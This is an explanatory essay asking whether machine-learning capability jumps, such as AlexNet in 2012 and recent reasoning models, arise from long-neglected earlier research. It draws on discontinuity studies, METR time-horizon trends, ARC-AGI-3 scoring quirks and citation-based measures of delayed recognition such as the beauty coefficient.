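# Do capability jumps in machine learning come from long-overlooked earlier work?

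## What it would mean for a jump to come from overlooked work

Machine learning systems learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Occasionally, a system does much better than expected from the earlier trend, and this gain is called a capability jump. Several famous jumps relied on techniques that researchers had published decades earlier, so the techniques behind the next one may already be in print, with hardly anyone reading about them.

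The best-known case is the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which research teams wrote programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The organisers scored each program by its top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. A University of Toronto team won with a program later named AlexNet, which had an error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) also reports AlexNet's error on photographs from the 2010 contest, where the earlier trend is easier to see. The 2010 winner had an error of 28.2% on those photographs. The best method published since then had reduced it to 25.7%, and AlexNet reduced it to 17.0%.

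Convolutional networks existed long before 2012. Kunihiko Fukushima created the first one with many layers in 1979, according to Durham University's *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI* (2024), and ten years later Le Cun, Boser and colleagues trained one to read handwritten digits. There is some truth in the view that the field ignored a winning idea for more than twenty years, and that anyone who had read the right papers could have predicted the jump in 2012. To judge how much, one needs to know what goes into such a system.

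### What goes into a neural network

A neural network is a large calculation made up of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total, and passes the output to the next layer. In AlexNet, the first layer took in the pixels of a photograph and the last gave a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. Between them were about 650,000 units and 60 million weights. A convolutional network reuses the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere. This also reduces the number of weights, which makes the network easier to train.

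Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the correct label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Backpropagation calculates those adjustments by working backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer, to find how much each weight contributed. AlexNet's training went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times and took five to six days on two graphics cards. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) records that the cards were in a computer in Alex Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house.

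How well a trained model performs depends on compute, training data and the algorithm. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For language models it is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of words or word fragments in the training text, so doubling both the model and the text quadruples the compute. A large network with too little training data memorises the examples and fails on new ones, a problem called overfitting. The algorithm is the method, including how the layers fit together, how the weights change, and any techniques that keep training stable. A better algorithm reaches a lower error with the same data and compute.

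An old paper can usually contribute only an algorithm. Compute and data tend to grow over the same years in which the algorithm comes back into use, which makes it hard to tell how much of a jump came from the algorithm.

### Old, neglected, and responsible for the gain

Anyone who says that AlexNet came from overlooked work is claiming that the idea was old, that the field had neglected it, and that it caused the gain. Any of these claims can be true without the others.

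Even the age of an idea can be hard to establish. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* (Schmidhuber, 2015) puts a continuous version in the early 1960s, the modern efficient version in 1970 and the first application to neural networks in 1982. The dates differ partly because the two writers are dating different things. AlexNet also had some recent parts. Its units used a simple function, the rectified linear unit, for which Krizhevsky and colleagues cite a 2010 paper. With this function, a small test network needed only a sixth as many training steps to reach a set error. Dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off half the units in a layer during training, dates from 2012, the same year as AlexNet.

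There is good evidence that researchers neglected neural networks, at least in computer vision. In a prologue to the 2017 reissue of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the field's leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks. Schmidhuber disputes the wider claim that researchers had abandoned convolutional networks. A system from his laboratory in Switzerland won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011 with half the error of the human participants, and in February 2012 Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, reported matching human performance on handwritten digits and traffic signs. Schmidhuber has an obvious stake in the matter, but Krizhevsky and colleagues themselves described their design as somewhat similar to an earlier one from his laboratory.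 Hsu, a historian at the Computer History Museum, says the Swiss group's wins drew a muted response because they were on smaller datasets. Krizhevsky's and Schmidhuber's accounts can both be true, because most of computer vision neglected convolutional networks while a few machine-learning laboratories never stopped working on them.

It is harder still to say what caused a jump, because the answer depends on what the new system is compared with. AlexNet's method looks decisive when compared with its 2012 rivals, because every entrant had the same 1.2 million labelled photographs. The Toronto team averaged the predictions of five networks trained on those photographs alone and got an error of 16.4%, almost ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. But the convolutional method cannot explain the difference between AlexNet and the digit reader of 1989, because both systems used it. Le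 Cun and colleagues had trained the digit reader on 7,291 handwritten digits and 2,549 printed ones. AlexNet had about 120 times as many examples, far faster chips, and the newer techniques. Krizhevsky and colleagues give much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks, but they call the ImageNet dataset the "essential missing ingredient".

### Four tests

A claim that a particular jump came from overlooked work therefore has to pass four tests.

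1. Age: someone published the idea many years before the jump.
2. Neglect: people who were able to use the idea ignored it.
3. Connection: the later builders drew on the earlier work, or could have used it sooner than they did.
4. Contribution: the idea accounts for a large part of the gain.

Under the neglect test, an idea is overlooked only if people who were able to use it did not. If everyone in a field knew the idea but nobody had the means to run it, it was impractical, which is a different problem with a different remedy. Years of low citation counts are the usual sign of neglect, but citations alone do not show who was able to use the idea. Ignoring an idea is also not always a mistake. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued in 1972 that a claim is "premature" when no simple series of logical steps connects its implications to accepted knowledge. He thought it appropriate for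 scientists to ignore such claims, according to *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later book on the subject.

The connection test has two parts, which need different evidence. The first is whether the builders drew on an old paper. We can check this from their references, their testimony, and records of who trained whom. AlexNet easily passes this part, because LeCun had been a postdoctoral researcher under Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, and the AlexNet paper cites both LeCun's early work and Fukushima's. The second part is whether somebody could have used the idea sooner. Any answer is a conjecture, so it needs criteria. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, offer some for a related problem, discoveries that surprise scientists by not having come earlier. We must be able to judge, in retrospect, that such a discovery was technically achievable with the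 methods of the earlier time, and that scientists working then could have understood it and appreciated its implications.

Their example is sexual recombination in bacteria, which Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum observed in 1946. The experiment was feasible in principle by 1908, but bacteriologists assumed that bacteria reproduce only by splitting, so almost nobody thought there was anything to look for. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, by contrast, was published in the 1860s, but biologists neglected it for thirty-five years. An overlooked machine learning technique is like Mendel's work in that it has already been published. But arguing that its neglect slowed the field requires much the same evidence that Zuckerman and Lederberg ask for in the bacterial case.

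The natural tool for the contribution test is an ablation, an experiment that removes one technique from a system and measures how much performance drops. Krizhevsky and colleagues ran several on AlexNet. Normalising the outputs of neighbouring units reduced top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points, and changing how the network condensed its intermediate results reduced it by 0.3. They did not report results for a version without convolution, the part with the long history.

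Another measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an older method's compute must grow to match a newer method's performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the simple example of a technique that halves the compute needed to reach a given error, which has a gain of 2. The gain can also change with the amount of compute, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tests whether the largest historical gains came from such scale-dependent techniques. If a technique helps little on a small machine and a lot on a large one, the people who tried it early and dropped it may have judged it correctly for the machines they had.

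### Rival explanations

An old idea can turn up in a system that makes a jump without having been overlooked, because it may have been known but impractical. Hooker gives this account of deep neural networks. Training them consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, which can be split into many small operations done at the same time. The general-purpose processors of the 1980s and 1990s passed data to and from memory through a single channel, which networks with many layers overloaded. Graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games and animation, turned out to suit the job. Hooker compares a Google system from 2012, which used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, with one published a year later that did the same with two cores and four graphics chips. Researchers knew of the idea well before then, and had pointed out the need for parallel hardware as early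 as the 1980s.

After allowing for this, the period of neglect is far shorter than the gap between 1989 and 2012 suggests. Nvidia released CUDA, the programming system that opened its graphics chips to general use, in 2007, and Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford completed ImageNet in 2009, so nobody before then could have built AlexNet as it was. The chips, the data and the old design were all available for about three years before anyone combined them, and the delay was shorter still if dropout was indispensable.

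This allowance may be too generous, because people build datasets and chips when they believe a method will make them worthwhile. Li began ImageNet against the conventional wisdom of the time, and most of the special-purpose AI machines that engineers built in the 1980s and early 1990s suited logic programming, the approach then in favour. If more people had believed in the overlooked methods, the data and hardware those methods needed might have arrived earlier. Neglect probably caused some of the impracticality, though no one can say how much. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and the same is true of a dataset that nobody assembled.

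Later researchers may also reinvent an idea independently. In 1972 the Japanese researcher Shun'ichi Amari outlined a learning algorithm mathematically equivalent to one that John Hopfield published in 1982, and Durham University notes that the North American researchers reached their conclusions separately. When this happens, the earlier paper contributes nothing to the later work, even if it contains the same idea, so it fails the first half of the connection test. It may still pass the second half, since a reader of Amari's paper could have had the result ten years sooner. Much of the argument about backpropagation, including most of Schmidhuber's complaint, is about who deserves credit. That is worth settling, but it is a separate question from whether the earlier work led to the later work, because an inventor can deserve full credit for an idea that others later found independently.

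Or the new system may use the old idea but owe its gain to scale or data. Schmidhuber draws roughly this lesson from his own group's work. In 2010 the group's plain deep network, running on graphics chips, set a record on a standard set of handwritten digits, which he took to suggest that exploiting modern hardware mattered more than new algorithms. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their results to improve if they just waited for faster chips and bigger datasets. Computing power for AI has grown exponentially since then. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays an estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025. With that much growth, almost any widely used technique will seem to have caused large gains unless someone runs the comparison without it.

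### Why the answer matters for foresight

What people trying to foresee abrupt progress would watch depends on which explanation is right. If jumps come from overlooked work, a small group with ordinary hardware could produce one by reading an old paper carefully. There might be very little warning, so searching the neglected literature would be worth a good deal of effort. If the ideas were known but impractical, the better signals are the price of computation and the appearance of new datasets, and many people will already know what to look for. If ideas are often reinvented, an old paper is a poor guide to timing, because its idea can return whether or not anyone reads it. If jumps come mostly from scale, the trend in compute is a better guide than any list of earlier papers.

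The problem persists despite the success of neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's argument to current systems. It argues that chip designers now optimise for the transformer, the network design behind most language models, and that this could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining all of it over several steps. Text diffusion might be overlooked, impractical on today's chips, or worse than the transformer. Forecasters most need to know what it would contribute at a scale nobody has yet paid for, which is much harder to find out than its age or how much attention it receives now.

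## Capability records: how often AI progress jumps

If capability jumps hardly ever happen, there are few for overlooked papers to explain. The most systematic attempt to count them is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop. The investigation, which the group last substantially updated in 2020, follows 38 trends in technology, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

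### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers estimate how fast a record had been rising, calculate how many years the latest gain would have taken at that rate, and subtract the years since the previous record. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new design reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the new design is 95 years ahead. AI Impacts calls a jump of more than ten years a substantial discontinuity and one of more than a hundred years a large one. A discontinuity is "robust" if the researchers judge that the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new record well outside any plausible continuation of it.

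By this measure, 20 of the 38 trends had at least one substantial discontinuity. There were 88 in all, but in most cases the earlier trend was too unclear for the departure to mean much. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. About a third of the trends contained a jump of this size. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to jump.

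Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity of even ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a 2008 program four years ahead of the trend stands out. The other trend was in image recognition, where AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead. The winning error in the ImageNet contest fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, to 25.8%. The version of AlexNet trained only on the contest's photographs reduced it by another 9.4 points the next year, almost four years of progress at the earlier rate. The lead grows to four years if error is measured on a logarithmic scale, and to six if its reciprocal is used. The researchers find these scales more plausible because reducing the error from 2% to 1% is harder than reducing it from 50% to 49%. But the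 earlier trend is based on only two data points, which are too few to show which scale is right.

The ten-year threshold also fits this case poorly. With error falling 2.4 points a year, even a program that made no mistakes in 2012 would have been only 9.75 years ahead, so it would not have counted as a discontinuity on the plain error scale. AlexNet's absence from the list of discontinuities is therefore weak evidence about whether it was a surprise.

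Several of the large jumps in other technologies had little to do with new ideas or overlooked ones. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a ship would be good to have. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this progress didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Anyone following aeroplane development could have seen the jump in Atlantic crossing speed coming. Grace thinks the same is true of the intercontinental missile.

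Grace also noticed that jumps and sharp changes in growth rate tend to occur together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change in growth rate, and in fourteen of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is often the start of a faster trend, and the two can be hard to tell apart while they are happening.

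### Time horizons

Records of AI capability are much better now than they were in 2012. The best known is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are for people, and the model itself usually finishes them in much less than two hours.

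*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose a new model has a horizon eight times as long as its predecessor's. That is three doublings, or 10.8 months of progress. If the predecessor came out three months earlier, the new model is 7.8 months ahead by AI Impacts' method, which is striking but far below the ten-year threshold. Ten years is 33 doublings at this pace, so a model would need a horizon about ten billion times longer to qualify. For a trend this fast, a better test is whether a new model falls outside the usual scatter around the trend line.

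The trend has become steeper. In March 2025, METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and an exponential curve fitted its estimates much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the series with more tasks and got a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the change came from the new task set, which lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, making the climb between them steeper.

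Uncertainty about a single model is a bigger problem for anyone looking for jumps. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast had been much too conservative. The estimate put Opus 4.6 roughly three months ahead of a trend that doubles every 131 days. But METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the task set had few tasks long enough to test such a model. The low end of that range would put Opus 4.6 behind the trend, and the high end would put it more than a year ahead.

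The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. The doubling time would be affected if METR had happened to hire stronger people for the harder tasks, and the public data are not enough to rule that out.

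### Whether progress sped up, and when

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress on METR's measure was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate. Developers had greatly increased the amount of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Greenblatt had thought this might produce very fast progress, but saw no very large jumps.

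By the following spring, the research group Epoch AI had enough data to compare eight kinds of curve on each of four measures of capability. It fitted the curves to the earlier models only, then checked which best predicted the later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Across these three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast, which fits the pattern Grace described of a jump together with a new growth rate.

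Epoch AI is cautious about naming a cause because several changes arrived within a few months of each other in 2024, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation used for each answer. Some smoothly accelerating curves also predict individual measures about as well as the pair of lines. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, which is based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. That series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be easy to miss.

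*WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) converts results on such problems into horizons like METR's and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months. The biggest step is, as one would expect, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, at 1.9 hours, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September, at 6.2 hours. That is about eight months of progress in three. By April 2025, the next model in the series had reached only 8.4 hours, almost exactly where the trend from June 2024 would have put it. On these problems, then, o1-preview brought a gain forward by a few months.

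Anthropic's Mythos models have again raised the question of whether AI progress jumped or its slope steepened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the speedup could be twofold. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the assessment's graph and found that a substantial jump with Mythos fitted well if the later slope was also about 1.6 times the earlier one. Outsiders cannot investigate this much further, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

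All of these records lean towards tasks that a computer can mark, which are also the tasks where reinforcement learning works best. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolated benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The speed-up of 2024 may therefore be real but mostly limited to programming and mathematics.

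### A steep score: ARC-AGI-3

The most abrupt record of 2026 is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out what the moves do and what counts as winning, then play levels that combine the rules in harder ways. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the games and that the leading AI models scored under 1% in March. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% on the same standard setup by November. METR's trend would have predicted that horizons would roughly triple between March and September, which seems too small an increase to account for the rise from under 1% to 62.7%.

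The scoring rule accounts for some of the steepness. *Schema* (2026) describes a score that depends on how many actions a model takes compared with a person playing for the first time, with a quadratic penalty for taking more. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the person earns 1% of the credit for a level. If it halves its actions three times, its credit rises to 4%, 16% and then 64%. A model improving at a steady rate would therefore seem to be stuck near zero and then to take off. Later levels also carry more weight, so a model that gets a little further into each game gains more than it would if all levels counted equally.

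Even without such a penalty, test scores tend to rise in an S-shape. Epoch AI models the probability that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, raising θ from −4 to 4 in steps of 2 gives success rates of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Scores on a test whose questions are all about equally hard will therefore go from almost 0% to almost 100% in a short time, and they give little information about progress before or after.

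The setup also affects the score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it had saved, and 99.9% when the setup preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. The weights were the same, so the 37-point difference comes from how the testers connected the model to the game. Hamza Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup that preserved its reasoning.

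Familiarity with a test can raise scores too. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models had trained, by accident or on purpose, on large numbers of puzzles like those in the first two versions of its ARC-AGI test. Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' number code for colours without being told it. The foundation tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making each game unlike the others and keeping most of them private.

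The rise is real. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which no model was close to doing in March. But under the scoring rule, the rise from 1% to 63% could have come from an eightfold gain in efficiency spread evenly over the period. Checking whether the gain was even would require action counts from the models released in between, on the same games and with the same setup.

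### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a version of this argument several years earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. In one, scores on simple arithmetic were close to zero for small versions of GPT-3 and rose sharply at about 13 billion weights.

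Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the sudden improvements came largely from how the tests were scored. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from about 0.1% to 3% to 35%. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers, its arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence involved one of two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

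Later work has restored part of the original claim. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On several tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until text prediction passed a certain threshold, even under continuous scoring. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) found that briefly training a small model on a task can reveal an ability that would otherwise appear only in a larger one. This let them predict some thresholds from models trained with a quarter of the compute. Some abilities therefore seem to appear abruptly as models grow, but they can sometimes be predicted.

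The dispute was about how abilities change with model size, whereas a capability jump is a sudden change over time. An ability that appears suddenly at 13 billion weights will surprise people if the next model is ten times bigger than the last. If developers had built models of every size in between, the same ability would have emerged over several releases.

### Candidate jumps

Four episodes have the best claim to be capability jumps, and they differ a good deal in how well the records support them.

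- Image recognition, 2012. This probably qualifies. AlexNet was three to six years ahead of the trend and far ahead of its closest rival. The weakness is the trend, which rests on two earlier contests.
- Large language models, from about 2019. As a single jump, this is the weakest of the four. METR's horizons rise along one exponential curve from GPT-2 onwards, and the ARC Prize Foundation attributes the gains of those years to more data and compute with no further change of architecture. Particular abilities did appear abruptly at particular sizes. There is no comparable series from before 2019 that would show whether the curve itself began with a jump.
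- Reasoning models, from late 2024. This is the best supported, with a one-off gain and a faster trend on three of Epoch AI's four measures. Models without reasoning also still did poorly on the first ARC test in March 2026, which suggests that scale alone would not have produced the gain. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and programming, and a smooth acceleration fits some of it nearly as well.
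- Learning unfamiliar games, 2026. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is beyond doubt and very large. Whether the underlying ability jumped is still open, because the test is less than a year old and its scoring exaggerates the later part of any steady improvement.

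## Citation histories across science: how delayed recognition is measured

Documenting a capability jump doesn't show whether researchers had neglected the ideas behind it. The usual evidence for neglect is a paper's citation history, the number of later papers that cite it each year. Most papers get most of their citations within a few years of publication. A paper with delayed recognition gets few citations for years and then a great many. Databases now hold citation histories for tens of millions of papers, so researchers can measure how common this pattern is across science.

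### From Mendel to sleeping beauties

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, had a practical reason to study neglected papers. His institute published citation counts, which are a poor way to judge scientists if important work often goes uncited for decades. In a short note in 1970, he asked whether biologists would have ignored Gregor Mendel if the index had existed at the time. He introduced the term "delayed recognition" in a 1980 essay, according to Mir and Ausloos (2025) in *Forsaking your own*.

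In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, Stent (1972) asked why biologists had made so little of Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that DNA carries heredity. He concluded that they could not yet connect it to accepted knowledge, and he called such a discovery premature. Somebody who knows the field has to judge whether a discovery was premature in this sense. Delayed recognition, by contrast, is only a pattern in yearly citation counts, so a computer can search for it, but the pattern does not show why the delay happened.

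Citation counts may not distinguish a paper that was overlooked from one that was known but not yet useful. Garfield (1990), in *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy*, looked for papers with ten or fewer citations a year at age 10 and at least ten times as many at age 20. Two of the papers he found rose late to more than 130 citations a year. Raymond Ahlquist's 1948 paper on the receptors through which adrenaline acts was overlooked, at least by his own account. A pharmacology journal had rejected it, and Ahlquist blamed ideas about adrenaline that had been developing since 1890. The other paper was Thomas Anderson's, from 1951, on a method of preparing specimens for the electron microscope. Anderson recalled that everyone knew about the method from the pictures he showed at meetings, but it became popular only when scanning electron microscopes became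 practical.

The name "sleeping beauty" comes from *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004). Anthony van Raan evaluated research professionally, and scientists had often told him that their uncited papers were ahead of their time. To find out how often this might be true, he searched about 20 million articles using three measures. The length of sleep is the number of years for which a paper gets little attention, and he tested lengths from five to ten years. The depth of sleep is the average number of citations a year in that period, with at most one counting as deep sleep and between one and two as lighter sleep. The intensity of awakening is the citation rate over the next four years. He excluded self-citations.

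The number of sleeping beauties, N, turned out to depend on the three measures in a regular way:

N ∝ *s*^−2.7 × *c*ₛ^2.5 × *c*ᵥ^−6.6

Here *s* is the length of sleep, *c*ₛ the number of citations during it and *c*ᵥ the number during the awakening. Doubling the required length of sleep makes sleeping beauties about 6.5 times rarer, while doubling the citations required during the awakening makes them almost 100 times rarer. Estimates of how common they are therefore depend heavily on how many citations a paper must receive during the awakening to count.

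Van Raan's most extreme case was a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that combines gravity with particle physics. Nobody else cited it for ten years, and then 64 papers cited it in four. Its prince, the later paper that drew attention to it, was by Joseph Polchinski. But Polchinski had rediscovered the phenomenon before a colleague at his institute in Santa Barbara remembered the Romans paper, so the old paper did not lead to the new result. By the connection test, this was a reinvention, although physicists could perhaps have saved some years if someone had read the paper earlier.

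### The beauty coefficient

A drawback of fixed thresholds is that a single citation can decide whether a paper qualifies. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced them with a single score, the beauty coefficient B. It compares a paper's citation history with a straight line from its count in the year of publication to its highest yearly count. The longer and further the history stays below the line, the higher the score.

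Let *c*ₜ be the number of citations at age *t*, and let *m* be the age at which the paper has its best year. The height of the line at age *t* is

ℓₜ = *c*₀ + (*c*ₘ − *c*₀) × *t*/*m*

and the beauty coefficient is the sum, over every age from 0 to *m*, of

(ℓₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ).

Dividing by the year's citations gives more weight to years with few citations. The maximum in the denominator avoids division by zero.

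A hypothetical paper receives 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 5, 20 and 40 citations a year from age 0 to age 10. A straight line from its first year's count to its peak rises by four citations a year.

| Age | Citations | Line | Gap | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
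| 6 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 7 | 2 | 28 | 26 | 13 |
| 8 | 5 | 32 | 27 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 20 | 36 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 100.2. Ke and colleagues place the awakening at the age when the history is furthest from the line, measured at right angles to it:

*d*ₜ = |(*c*ₘ − *c*₀)*t* − *m* *c*ₜ + *m* *c*₀| / √((*c*ₘ − *c*₀)² + *m*²)

The denominator is the same for every age, and the numerator is *m* times the gap between the line and the history. The awakening is therefore the year when the gap is widest. In the example this is age 8, when the gap is 27, just before citations jump from 5 to 20.

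A paper scores zero if its yearly citations rise in a straight line to their peak, or if they peak in its first year. Papers whose citations rise quickly and then level off have negative scores. Citations after the peak don't affect the score.

The score is very sensitive to a handful of early citations. If the invented paper had received two at age 6 instead of none, that year would contribute 11 instead of 24, and B would fall to about 87. The score also combines how long a paper was neglected with how many citations it received in its best year, so very different histories can produce the same score. For a paper with no citations before its best year, B equals *c*ₘ(*m* − 1)/2. A paper that receives its first citations at age 10, 400 of them that year, therefore scores 1,800, as does one that receives its first 40 at age 91.

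### Twenty-two million papers

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers in the Web of Science, a database covering the natural and social sciences, and for about 385,000 physics papers. They included only papers with at least one citation, which excluded nearly 13 million others from the larger set. The scores range from slightly below zero to 11,600, with no gap or bump separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. Van Raan had also described a continuous range, but from a much narrower set of cases. A score of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1%, so the invented paper, with its 70 citations, would be well within that group.

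Late peaks could arise by chance, or because papers with many citations tend to attract more. The researchers tested both explanations on the physics data with null models, which are simulations that leave out whatever might be special about sleeping beauties. The first model reshuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's total and allowing no paper to cite a later one. The second rebuilt the literature year by year, and the probability that a new reference went to a given earlier paper was proportional to one plus the citations that paper already had. The highest score in the first model was 30, while one real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722. The second model also produced a much smaller range of scores than the real data.

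Chance and accumulated popularity therefore cannot explain the extreme cases. But neither model allows for a whole subject coming into fashion, which seems to be part of the explanation. The highest-scoring physics papers fall into a few topics, and papers on the same topic have very similar histories. In these cases physicists had passed over the whole topic. This happened even to famous physicists. Albert Einstein's 1935 paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, on whether quantum mechanics is complete, has an awakening date of 1994.

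The most useful finding is that for about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline, as judged by the journals involved. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a conflict within a small group, published in an anthropology journal, went almost unnoticed for about 30 years. Then Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used its data to test a method of finding communities in networks, and other network scientists did the same. Few people had any use for Zachary's data as a benchmark until such methods existed.

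Researchers in one discipline may well overlook useful work from another. Zachary's paper suggests a different possibility, that the future users do not exist yet. William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a method for making graphite oxide in 1958, and the paper's awakening came in 2007. Aghayeva, in *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, attributes this to the method's relevance to graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. Chemists in the 1960s probably did not miss an opportunity by leaving the paper uncited.

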